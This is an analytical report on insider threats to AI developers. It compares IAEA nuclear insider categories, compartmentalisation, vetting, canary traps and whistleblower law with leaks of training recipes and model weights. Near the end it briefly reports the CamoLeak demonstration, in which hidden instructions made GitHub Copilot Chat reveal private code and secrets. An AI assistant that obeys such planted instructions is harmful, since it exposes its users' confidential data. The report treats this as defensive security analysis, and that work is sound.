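### Whether Ruth is a passive insider or a thief

Ruth fits the IAEA's definition of a passive insider if the malicious act is her listener's later use of the recipe, because then she, like Daniel, has only helped someone else do wrong. US law gives this reading some support, because a company can be liable for using a trade secret that it knows was improperly obtained.

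However, the guide also says that thieves may target sensitive information. If the recipe is the target, Ruth has completed the theft herself, by stealth. That would make her an active, non-violent insider, like an employee who smuggles out uranium. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 supports this reading, because under it someone can steal a trade secret by communicating it without authorisation, even if they never copy a file.

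If disclosing sensitive information makes Ruth a thief, it makes Daniel one too, because details of a site's defences are also sensitive information. The passive category is then almost empty. The guide allows this reading because its definition of an insider covers "other acts determined by the State to have an adverse impact on nuclear security", and a state could decide that unauthorised disclosure is one of them.

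The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs is hard to classify for the same reason. He was a passive insider if the malicious act was building the Soviet bomb, but a thief if it was taking the design.

The difficulty arises because the guide's categories combine what the insider does with whether anyone else still has to act. These usually go together for uranium, since nobody can hand over uranium by describing it. When the target is information, an insider can hand it over by describing it, without anyone else having to act.

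| | Someone else still has to act | The loss is complete |
|---|---|---|
| The insider only talks | Daniel describes the defences | Ruth explains the recipe |
| The insider does more | An employee switches off an alarm for thieves | A researcher copies the weights and hands them over |

Calling Ruth passive is reasonable, because monitoring files and doors will miss her just as it misses Daniel. But her employer must not assume it will have a later chance to prevent the harm, as Daniel's employer might have.

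The IAEA could make the distinction clearer. According to the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI, 2025), the agency is revising both the document that is the source of the guide's definition of an insider and the one that defines a design basis threat.

### Whether an informant would fear identification

Even if the IAEA is right that passive insiders fear identification, a developer still needs something that makes identification likely.

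If someone steals the weights, investigators can ask who knew about the weakness the thieves used. The IAEA recommends recording who looked at sensitive information and when. If Daniel was one of 12 people who opened the description of a particular server, he has reason to worry.

Ruth has less reason to worry. Her listener trains a better model, which another team might have done without her help, so her employer may never suspect a leak. If it does, it will have about 1,000 suspects, assuming Dean correctly estimated how many employees know a leading developer's secrets. The recipient might reveal more by copying an odd, arbitrary choice that only one team had made, but it can avoid this by not publishing its methods.

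The assumption is therefore useful against informants like Daniel, though it is doubtful for people who act from conviction or under coercion. It may be equally true of Ruth, but it protects her employer much less.

### Small amounts over a long time

The guide distinguishes abrupt theft, committed in a single act, from protracted theft, in which an insider repeatedly takes small quantities. An insider might do this to keep each theft too small for the site's instruments to detect. The IAEA warns that small amounts of less sensitive material can add up to a quantity that needs much stronger protection.

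Protracted theft is a good description of how someone would have to steal a model's weights under a limit on outgoing data. The IAEA wants operators to detect such theft before the insider has accumulated a target quantity, and a developer can set a similar threshold in gigabytes.

Ruth's dinners resemble protracted theft less closely. Two thefts of a kilogram of uranium always add up to two kilograms, but Ruth's listener learns nothing new when she repeats herself. A single sentence about which method worked may also be more useful to the listener than the rest of the conversation. Her employer therefore cannot set a meaningful target quantity for what she says.

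The IAEA also points out that an insider who repeats the same action is more likely to be caught. Suppose the employer has a 2% chance of noticing each meeting between Ruth and her listener. Over ten meetings, the chance of noticing at least one is 18%. If she can explain the important part in a single half-hour call, the chance is 2%.

What does carry over is the warning that small losses add up, since a recipient can assemble a method from several researchers' remarks.

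### When the employer finds out

According to the IAEA, the response to a passive insider should depend on whether the person is detected when obtaining the information, when passing it on, or when an investigation is complete. This approach also works for AI researchers, but the remedies for Ruth's disclosures are weaker.

| When the employer finds out | Information about the defences | A training recipe |
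|---|---|---|
| When the informant obtains it | Withdraw access before anything leaks | Withdraw access before anything leaks |
| When the informant passes it on | Change the defences before an attack | Prevent further disclosures |
| When the investigation is complete | Change the defences, if there is still time | Take legal action and look for other informants |

The best time to detect Ruth is before she tells anyone, but that is also when she is hardest to detect, because she learns the recipe by doing her job. The IAEA treats an employee's attempt to obtain information without permission as a possible sign of preparation. This sign could expose Ruth if she searched for another team's methods, but not if she described only her own work.

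### Detection, delay and recovery

Most of the guide's detection measures monitor a place or an object. They include cameras, searches, radiation detectors at exits, and the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to work in sight of each other. None of these would detect a conversation over dinner. Software that flags unusual computer use might catch an informant who looks up details beforehand. The IAEA also recommends examining weak signals together, because several that seem insignificant separately may point to a malicious act.

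The guide's delay measures, such as locks and restraints, slow an insider down to give others time to respond. The IAEA accepts that physical barriers may not protect computer systems, because an insider with valid credentials may be able to reach them remotely. It recommends relying more on prevention, detection and response for these systems. Barriers are even less useful against someone who already remembers the secret.

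Much of the delay in Ruth's case comes after the leak, while the recipient's engineers write the code and run experiments. This may take months. Guards can use the minutes it takes to break into a vault to stop the thief, but Ruth's employer cannot interrupt work at another organisation and may not know that it is happening.

Police who find stolen uranium can take it back, but a developer cannot recover a leaked recipe or copied weights. Recovery fails because the target is information, and it would fail even if the insider did more than talk. The guide considers an active, non-violent insider neutralised once someone identifies them. Identifying Ruth would stop her from revealing more, but her listener would still have what she had already said.

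### Counting nuclear material and counting secrets

Nuclear operators can also look for theft by checking their accounts. The IAEA says that material accounting contributes to security mainly because it gives an operator precise knowledge of what nuclear material it has, how much and where. In simplified form, the operator calculates

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

and compares the result with a measurement. A store that opens with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30 should contain 90. If staff measure 89.6, they have to find out whether the missing 0.4 kilograms is a measurement error or a theft.

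Copying a file creates no such shortage, because the original remains. A developer can still list the authorised copies of its weights, log every new one and investigate any that nobody can explain. This accounting is weaker, but it could reveal a theft.

A developer cannot make such a list of what its staff remember. The closest substitute is a record of who has looked at which information. That record shows who might know a secret, but not whether they have told anyone. The number of people who have known the secret can only grow. When an employee leaves, the IAEA recommends cancelling access, changing passwords and using a non-disclosure agreement to protect sensitive information, but the employee still remembers what they learned.

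A developer worried about people like Ruth therefore has to rely mainly on what the guide calls preventive measures, such as vetting staff, limiting what each person knows and treating employees well. The IAEA believes these can be effective but says they are difficult to evaluate quantitatively. A nuclear operator can often quantify the chance of detection and the speed of a response, and so estimate how often its guards would stop a theft. An AI developer probably cannot produce a comparable figure for leaks of a recipe.

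### What a state can do and an employer cannot

The guide assumes that a state and an operator share the work. The state describes the threat and decides which jobs require vetting and how vetting works. The operator has to submit its security plan when it applies for a licence. AI developers usually don't need a licence to train a model, and they generally have to assess the threat and choose a vetting policy themselves. They also probably know less than intelligence agencies about who might be trying to recruit their staff.

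The IAEA suggests that vetting may draw on criminal, financial and medical records, references and social media, but accepts that national laws may restrict this. A private employer can usually see much less than a state agency. In March, the IAEA (2026) published a guide to trustworthiness programmes that covers access to sensitive information and digital assets as well as nuclear material. An IAEA draft on the subject leaves it to states to establish and maintain such a programme.

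The guide also assumes that few people have access and recommends keeping the number to the minimum necessary, whereas many of Dean's 1,000 employees presumably use the secrets every day. A developer could reduce the number, but that would change how its researchers work together.

Finally, a state and a company may weigh the harm from a leak differently. If a leaked method helps someone misuse AI, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. When a developer decides what to spend on security, it has much less commercial reason to consider their losses than its own.

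### Rules for nuclear information

The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), No. 23-G in the same series, avoids the question of whether Ruth is a thief. It is about protecting information whose disclosure could compromise nuclear security. The guide treats information as knowledge in any form, and includes intangible knowledge in what a security programme should cover.

The 2015 guide defines a leak as an unauthorised disclosure, whether deliberate or accidental, and a loss as the result of theft or of a failure to secure information or the equipment that holds it. Ruth and Daniel are responsible for leaks, as is a researcher who accidentally reveals something at a conference, but copying the weights file would be a loss.

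The guide also covers both kinds of information, listing details of security systems and of sensitive technology among the things that may need protection. An annex recommends considering whether disclosure would help someone plan a theft, which is the concern with Daniel, or use design information to make a nuclear device, which is closer to the concern with Ruth.

Much of the IAEA's advice suits AI developers. The agency notes that restricting information may be impossible or ineffective once it has spread, so classifying it correctly at the start matters. It recommends guidance on reviewing conference presentations beforehand, and it wants operators to report significant breaches to the authorities, even embarrassing ones.

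The IAEA warns that protecting information separately at each facility will not be effective, because a leak at one facility can affect others that hold similar information. AI developers have the same problem if several of them know the same unpublished method. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of keeping the method secret for a year, it has only a 59% chance of staying secret that long.

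The analogy is weaker for commercial secrets. In the IAEA's 2015 example of a classification scheme, information is CONFIDENTIAL, the middle level, if its disclosure would substantially undermine a major organisation's finances. But the IAEA's draft replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), excludes information valuable only to an organisation's operations or finances.

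Under a similar rule for AI, a method that makes a model better at designing weapons would clearly count as sensitive, while one that makes a shopping assistant cheaper would not. Ruth's unpublished change falls between the two. It made a training run cheaper, but a recipient could spend the savings on a more capable model, which might be dangerous.

The IAEA draft also warns that people may reveal sensitive information in casual conversation without understanding its value. Security staff cannot label an idea that someone is explaining the way they can label a document and control who reads it. For this reason, the agency says, the usual measures generally work only on documents and other recorded information, equipment and individuals. It recommends security training even where technical measures might not be effective. Training is sensible, but it offers much weaker protection than is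 available for a file.

Bowen and Hobbs (2014) wrote in *Sensitive Nuclear Information* that such information is hard to protect because it is varied, different communities hold it and there are many ways to transfer it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar reasons why algorithmic secrets are hard to protect.

### Restricted Data

The United States has a stricter system for nuclear weapons knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. The definition applies to data produced by anyone, including people who don't work for the government. The bomb design that three physicists produced at Livermore from public sources was legally Restricted Data as soon as they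 wrote it down.

This system would cover someone in Ruth's position much more clearly than the passive insider category does. Disclosing Restricted Data can be a crime even if nobody commits a further malicious act. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment if the person intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The law also covers former employees, who fall outside the IAEA's definition of an insider.

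The government has used this power over a private company's technology at least once. In 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of the Australian company Silex Systems' laser process for enriching uranium. The department could do this because the process produced nuclear material. An AI training method, however valuable, would normally fall outside the Act, so a similar system for AI would probably need a new law.

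A law restricting knowledge of AI training would be difficult to write. In 1946, the US government and its partners controlled most of what anyone knew about building an atomic bomb. But several competing companies already know how to train frontier models, and researchers have published many of the basic methods. Lawmakers would also have to decide which improvements were dangerous enough to restrict, even though the same method can improve both a medical assistant and a cyberweapon.

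Courts have also never fully settled whether the government can restrict information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. After a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped the case before an appeals court had ruled.

Making disclosure a crime would also not help a developer detect it. A severe penalty may deter people who expect to be caught, but Ruth's main advantage is that her employer may never learn of the leak. Restricted Data is therefore a better model than the passive insider for deciding which disclosures are harmful, but not necessarily for preventing them.

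### Informants and RAND's third attacker level

RAND's security levels raise a different classification problem, because they put insiders and criminal hackers together at the third of five levels. RAND's 2024 study described the strongest attackers at that level as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. At the fourth level, a state's standard operation might involve a hundred people, a year and $10 million. At the fifth, one of a state's highest-priority operations might involve a thousand people, several years and $1 billion.

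The third level is reasonable for a disgruntled employee acting alone, but misleading for an informant who works with a state. Daniel might have no technical skill or money, but the state could combine what he says with a fourth-level operation. A developer that had built third-level defences and considered its insider risk covered would be unprepared for this.

Ruth's case is slightly different, because the conversation is equally easy whether her listener represents a state or a small company. A state may be better at finding her, persuading her and using the recipe. This may help explain why the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged human intelligence threats highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. It also means that a recipe's protection against disclosure in conversation does not depend on the attacker's resources in the way that a computer system's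 protection does.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal insider-threat programmes at the third insight security level (ISL3), one of their five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets. They reserve stronger measures, such as government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, for the fourth and fifth levels. So their study allows for states that use human sources, but a developer might see "insider threats" beside ISL3 and assume that level is enough.

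They also suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its algorithmic secrets only at the second. The developer would then have strong protection against insiders who could copy the weights, but might have little against people like Ruth. This would make sense if it expected attackers to want the weights much more than the secrets, but a state-backed rival may want both.

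### A design basis threat for AI developers

A design basis threat could prevent some of this confusion by describing the attacker and the inside help together. Proposals to create one for AI developers are hard to find. The closest alternatives start from RAND's levels.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their framework as a way to determine what security a developer would need to protect a particular secret against an attacker of a particular strength. A design basis threat has a similar purpose, but in the nuclear system the state decides which attacker to plan for, while RAND leaves that choice to whoever uses the framework. Two developers with equally valuable recipes could therefore prepare for very different attackers, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

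In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), some of the researchers who worked on RAND's study of weights call for a larger state role. They want a national programme to reach the fifth level of security, so that AI systems can withstand the overwhelming majority of attackers. Its main areas of work would be personnel security, hardware, software and facilities. The inclusion of personnel suggests that they expect some attackers to have inside help. They describe the dangers as theft, malicious modification and sabotage, but it is unclear whether Ruth's dinners would count as theft.

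An AI design basis threat modelled on the American nuclear rule would cover Daniel fairly well. It could describe a state-backed team trying to steal the weights with information from an employee. A regulator could test defences against such a team with the kind of attack by well-informed outside experts that RAND recommends.

Ruth would need a separate entry, because her case requires no outside attack. The entry might describe one researcher who knows a complete training recipe and explains it to a capable foreign developer, away from work and without using company equipment. A regulator could not easily test defences against this by staging an attack, but it could check how many people knew each recipe, whether their employer had vetted them and whether staff knew how to report a suspicious approach. Those checks would show whether the employer had taken precautions, but not how likely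 the precautions were to stop Ruth from talking.

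## Measures against informants and what they cost research

An employer may be unable to stop employees from talking over dinner, but it can limit how many of them know sensitive information. The main way to do this is compartmentalisation. In the security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, it becomes stricter and more disruptive as the expected attacker gets stronger.

### How compartments work at each level

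The RAND study follows one request through a fictional company. Dr Chen chooses training data and wants to know how it affects a recipe that another team developed.

At the first insight security level (ISL1), the company has ordinary good security, such as encrypted messages and proper login checks, but no compartments. Any employee can open the other team's files, so Chen reads the entire recipe.

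ISL2 introduces an informal need-to-know rule. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the recipe team. The head sends a summary of how the data affects the recipe, because Chen doesn't need the recipe itself. The rule relies on managers' judgement and a culture of not sharing everything by default.

At ISL3 the compartments become formal. Each has a codeword (ALPINE for the recipe, SUMMIT for the data), a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the list. If a member of ALPINE sends SUMMIT a summary that leaves out the techniques, the company logs the transfer, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before. An employee who asked several compartments for material would leave a noticeable pattern.

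ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. Two members of ALPINE have to approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark, and the operating system tracks any document she derives from it.

At ISL5, nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments belongs to any other compartment. Chen's team and the ALPINE team work in separate, shielded facilities, and Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Administrators without access to the technical content forward her request. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a storage device. Anyone who changes compartments may first have to wait through a cooling-off period.

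Some of these measures do not help against someone who talks. Separate encryption keys protect files, but if Ruth belongs to ALPINE, she knows the recipe at every level. Against people like her, the largest gain may come from moving from ISL1 to ISL2, which slows research little and greatly reduces the number of employees who know the recipe. ISL5 also prevents members of different teams from having lunch together, where they might piece together information the company keeps separate.

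Chen's summary also reveals some information, because a capable outsider who learned from her which kinds of data make the recipe efficient might be able to work out part of the method.

### What nuclear operators divide

The IAEA wants operators to compartmentalise physical areas, duties, time and information, so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. An employee might be able to enter one vault but not another, or only during their own shift. The operator divides documents into separately controlled pieces and gives each computer user only the privileges their work requires.

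This advice works well for Daniel's kind of information. The IAEA singles out information about weaknesses in the security system for strong protection and compartmentalisation. If Daniel knows where the weights are but not what triggers an alarm, his listener needs another source. If Daniel tries to find out himself, he must go beyond his normal work, and a colleague may notice.

Dividing knowledge among staff protects a training recipe less well than it protects security barriers. A thief who knows how to pass nine of ten barriers may still get nothing, but someone who learns nine-tenths of a recipe can probably train a better model than before. Limits on working hours do not help, because Ruth still remembers the recipe after her shift.

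The IAEA also recommends revising an area's access rules when its processes or configuration change. AI researchers change their methods far more often than a nuclear fuel store changes its procedures, so a developer would have to revise its access lists constantly or leave staff without information they need.

### How much a smaller group helps

Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each independently has a chance p of disclosing it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^N, so

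chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 0.1% chance of disclosing it each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disclosure in a year is 39% with 500 people and 5% with 50. Over five years, the chances rise to 92% and 22%.

Dividing researchers into compartments reduces the size of leaks more reliably than their number. If a developer divides 500 researchers into ten compartments of 50, all 500 still know something they could reveal, and the chance that at least one of them talks within a year is still 39%. But each compartment has only a 5% chance of leaking in that year, and whoever talks can reveal only what researchers in that compartment know.

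The independence assumption may well be wrong. Mass redundancies or a bitter dispute about the company's direction could make many employees more willing to talk at the same time. Suppose p is 1% in one year out of ten and zero in the others, which keeps the average at 0.1%. With 500 people, a leak is almost certain in the bad year, and the average yearly chance is about 10%. With 50 people, the average yearly chance is 4%. Reducing the group is still worthwhile, but it helps much less than in the first calculation.

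An adversary also chooses whom to approach. If a foreign intelligence service approaches ten people a year who know the secret, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to talk, the chance that at least one talks is 40% whether 50 people know the secret or 500. The smaller group is safer only if the service has trouble identifying its members. This is a good reason to use codewords and keep membership lists secret, although colleagues, conference papers and professional networking sites may reveal many of the names anyway.

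### What other measures can do about speech

Several other measures can affect an informant, either before the conversation or during the investigation that follows.

| Measure | Before a disclosure | After a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | May exclude a risky applicant or reveal that an employee needs help | Little |
| Training against elicitation | Helps staff recognise probing questions | Encourages staff to report what they said |
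| Access records | May deter an informant or reveal unusual searches | Shorten the list of suspects |
| Marked versions | May deter an informant who knows about them | May identify the source |
| Publication review | Removes secrets from papers and talks | Little |
| Travel rules | Prevent some meetings | Give investigators a record of declared trips |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce background screening of new staff at ISL3. Screening can reveal a false work history or large debts, but someone who passes may develop a motive later. The IAEA therefore recommends reassessing employees periodically, and more often if they have more access.

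Even thorough government vetting misses spies. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen both had high-level American clearances. Montes passed information to Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest, and Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for more than two decades.

Training helps mainly against elicitation. A researcher who knows that a friendly stranger may be collecting information can change the subject and report the conversation. Ruth already knows what her listener wants, so a course on recognising elicitation will not stop her. But the IAEA says that awareness programmes can also reduce the risk of blackmail and encourage employees to report intimidation. It also suggests considering help for staff with financial, medical or psychological problems. Someone under pressure is more likely to come forward if they expect help instead of dismissal.

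Compartments make access records more useful, because investigators who suspect a leak from ALPINE have 50 people to consider instead of 500. If passive insiders fear identification, as the IAEA assumes, a shorter list of suspects may also deter them.

Marked versions, sometimes called canary traps, are more precise. For ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving people slightly different versions of a recipe or its settings, then watching for any of them outside the company. Six small details with two variants each make 64 combinations, enough to give each of 50 people a unique one. Unlike a watermark on a document, a marked setting can still identify an informant who repeats the number in conversation.

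However, Ruth may describe the method without mentioning any of the marked details, and the trap also fails if the recipient keeps its methods private. Ruth's team needs the correct settings to do its work, so the company can alter only details that make no difference. Even these changes can slow research. If two colleagues compare notes and find different numbers, they may waste a day looking for a mistake, or they may discover the trap.

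Publication review can stop a researcher from putting a secret on a conference slide, but it cannot control what the researcher says when someone asks a question afterwards. Travel rules reduce opportunities for meetings in places where a hostile service can operate easily, though Ruth's dinners could just as well take place near her home.

For ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose much stricter measures. Staff may discuss the most sensitive secrets only in approved secure areas and may not work on them remotely. The company might also require staff to live on or beside the site, which would limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. This would make Ruth's dinners harder to arrange, but few companies could require it without losing many of their researchers.

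### The dispute at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project faced the same choice between secrecy and collaboration. Leslie Groves, the army general in charge, wanted each person to know what they needed for their job and nothing else. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". He also believed it made people more efficient by keeping them focused on their own work.

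J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, thought that the scientists there had to discuss their problems with one another, so he held a regular colloquium where they could hear about progress and difficulties across the laboratory. Groves disliked this but accepted it. The army compensated by isolating the whole site, censoring residents' mail and restricting their travel. In effect, Los Alamos became one large compartment within which scientists could talk fairly freely.

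The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known evidence for Oppenheimer's side in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. Young army technicians were running calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the calculations were for, and had solved three problems in nine months. Feynman got permission to tell them. They solved nine in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate.

Feynman credited the change to the technicians' new enthusiasm, but he had also taken over the group, which reorganised its work at about the same time. He also told the story some thirty years later. Still, it is plausible that people who know the purpose of a calculation will find better ways to do it.

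Secrecy could also be dangerous. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, did not know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem, and the army then allowed Feynman to explain the danger to the plant's staff.

The espionage at Los Alamos gives Groves some support. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, gave Soviet intelligence rough sketches of parts his workshop was making. They were much less informative than the description from Klaus Fuchs, who was on the scientific staff. But Greenglass was not a physicist and would probably have understood less even with the same access.

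Closing the colloquium might not have stopped Fuchs, who needed to know much of the plutonium bomb's design to work on its physics. Compartmentalization cannot keep a secret from the people developing it, so Ruth would still know her own recipe under Groves's rules.

### Whether the benefits justify the lost productivity

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about security measures that would slow research or damage an organisation's culture. The dispute was over whether the benefits justified the drawbacks for a particular organisation. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that its drawbacks were substantial.

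The burden rises steeply at the higher levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to add little, and compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably reshape how a company works. At ISL5, the company would make no exceptions to its rules even if a system failed. Secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to establish, so a developer has to start on them before it discovers a spy.

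The study does not estimate how much compartments slow research, but a rough calculation can show how large a slowdown would outweigh their benefit. Suppose that reducing the number of people who know a secret from 500 to 50 lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to 5%, and that a leak would let a competitor gain four months on the developer. The smaller group then saves an average of 0.34 × 4, or about 1.4 months of lead a year. If compartments slowed research by more than about 11%, the developer would lose more than 1.4 months of progress a year and be worse off.

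The 11% figure depends on an invented chance of disclosure, and it counts a month of lost progress the same as a month gained by a competitor. But slower research sets the developer back against all its competitors, while a leak initially helps only the recipient. However, if the recipient might use the secret to do serious harm, society could benefit from the compartments even though the developer lost money on them.

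Researchers also need to combine ideas from different fields. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see this as a particular problem for the ISL5 rule against belonging to more than one top compartment. If the person who could connect two ideas never hears about one of them, nobody may notice what the company has missed. This makes the harm compartments do to research harder to measure than the cost of a guard or an alarm.

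### Privacy and suspicion of foreign-born staff

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include an insider-risk programme that combines data on building entry, travel, unusual meetings, and the content of employees' communications. Staff with access to the most sensitive secrets would also have to disclose relationships that might create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. These measures could uncover a contact such as Ruth's listener, but they also intrude on the private lives of people who have done nothing wrong. Some of the monitoring may be illegal.

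Most of the people such a programme flags will probably be innocent. Dean assumed that five of the roughly 1,000 knowledgeable employees at a leading developer were already passing on information. If the programme flagged 80% of informants and 5% of everyone else, it would flag four informants and about 50 innocent people, so each flagged employee would have only about a 7% chance of being an informant. A flag may justify a discreet check, but it is very weak grounds for dismissal.

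Foreign-born staff are especially likely to come under unfair suspicion. From 2018 to 2022 the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics. Several of these prosecutions failed. The department denied that bias had driven its decisions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023), a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and about 61% had thought about leaving the country. The respondents may not be representative, because worried scientists had more reason to reply.

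Suspicion of this kind could seriously harm an AI developer. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict certain secrets at ISL5 to people with security clearance from a single country, such as cleared US persons. An American developer that applied this rule widely could lose many of its best researchers, some of them to foreign competitors.

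The rule responds to a real risk, since an authoritarian government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live in the country. But place of birth is a poor guide to who will talk. Greenglass and Theodore Hall, who both informed the Soviet Union about Los Alamos, were born in New York City. An employee with family abroad may also be more willing to report such a threat to an employer that has not treated them as a suspect.

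### Reporting a danger to a regulator

Suppose Daniel finds that a model can give dangerous help with a biological weapon, but his employer tells the government that it cannot. If he reports the test results to a regulator, he reveals confidential information without his employer's permission. He is still not a passive insider, because a regulator is not an adversary and his purpose is to prevent harm.

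The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes a similar distinction. Under it, a person is not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would protect a confidential report about false statements to the government if making them was illegal. It would not protect Daniel if he posted the details online, and it may not protect an employee who reports something dangerous but legal.

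California has filled part of this gap. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Daniel's job probably qualifies, but Ruth's may not, even though she could learn of an equally serious danger while designing a training run.

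Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers, from ISL2 onwards, to protect employees who report security concerns. Some of their later measures could undermine this. Access records and marked versions can identify a whistleblower as easily as an informant, so an employee who fears retaliation may stay silent. Compartments may also prevent anyone from seeing enough of a project to recognise a danger, as secrecy did at Oak Ridge.

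A whistleblower still increases the number of people who know a secret. A regulator can reduce this risk by providing a secure channel and asking only for what it needs. To show that his employer had concealed a test result, Daniel would need to disclose the result and how he obtained it, but not where the company keeps the weights.

### AI assistants that cross the boundaries

An AI assistant that reads all researchers' files could undo a company's efforts to keep them separated. If the assistant can read both ALPINE and SUMMIT, it might answer Chen's question with the details that her colleagues had removed from the summary, without her breaking any rule. In the exposure calculation, giving all 500 researchers such an assistant could raise the number who can find out a secret from 50 back to 500.

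This also makes an informant more useful. Ruth could ask the assistant about another team's work, remember the answer and repeat it at dinner. She would not have to copy a file or persuade a colleague to talk.

How well a developer can keep an assistant from revealing restricted information depends on how the assistant obtained it. If the assistant looks up documents when someone asks a question, the developer can limit the search to files that the user already has permission to open. If the assistant was trained on the documents, their contents may have become part of its weights, and the developer can't reliably make them available to some users but not others. The safest solution is a separate model for each compartment, but this costs more and gives each team an assistant trained on less information.

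Permissions can also fail. In a 2025 demonstration called CamoLeak, security researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and secrets from private repositories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who cite the demonstration, want developers at ISL2 to review any use of sensitive secrets as training data. At ISL4, they would forbid people who work with such secrets to use coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

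An assistant that logs its users' questions might also help the company detect an informant. The log would show when a researcher suddenly asked about several other teams' methods, whereas a conversation in the corridor would leave no record. But honest researchers also ask wide-ranging questions, and an informant who knows about the log can ask only about their own work.

### What developers have done

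The most detailed account of how a frontier developer compartmentalizes information is a July 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI, based partly on unnamed people close to the company. Several other outlets repeated its findings without independently confirming them.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced*, OpenAI adopted "information tenting", which limited employees to projects they had specific clearance for. It also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more strictly.

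OpenAI used tenting while developing its reasoning model o1. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces. The rule covered speech as well as files, which is unusual among the measures developers have made public. It would have reduced the number of people who overheard something useful, but it could not control what project members said elsewhere.

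The report also gives some evidence of the harm to research. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said of the policy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but does not say by how much. OpenAI has since refined the approach, according to Maginative.

Project-specific clearance resembles the formal compartments of ISL3, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve biometric controls and isolated networks for ISL4. OpenAI may therefore have been using measures from both levels, but it had not necessarily reached either, because each requires many other measures that the articles do not mention.

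Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, was more explicit about what it did not cover. It required strong protection for the weights of certain models against criminals, corporate spies and most employees, but treated "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope for that level of security. A sophisticated insider was someone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

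Daniel would have counted as a sophisticated insider under this definition, even with no technical skill at theft, because he runs the weights to test them. Anthropic also excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, including by compromising insiders. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that models at this level would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. That argument may be sound for a single model's weights, but it is less convincing for training secrets, which a state could use to build more capable models later. The standard covered only theft of weights, so it would not have applied to Ruth's disclosures even without the exclusion.

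In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to centre on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and weakened its earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The 2025 exclusion is therefore not a reliable guide to how the company now treats sophisticated insiders. Outsiders can learn more about a company's defences from a risk report than from a fixed standard, but the report does not by itself oblige the company to withstand an informant working with a state.
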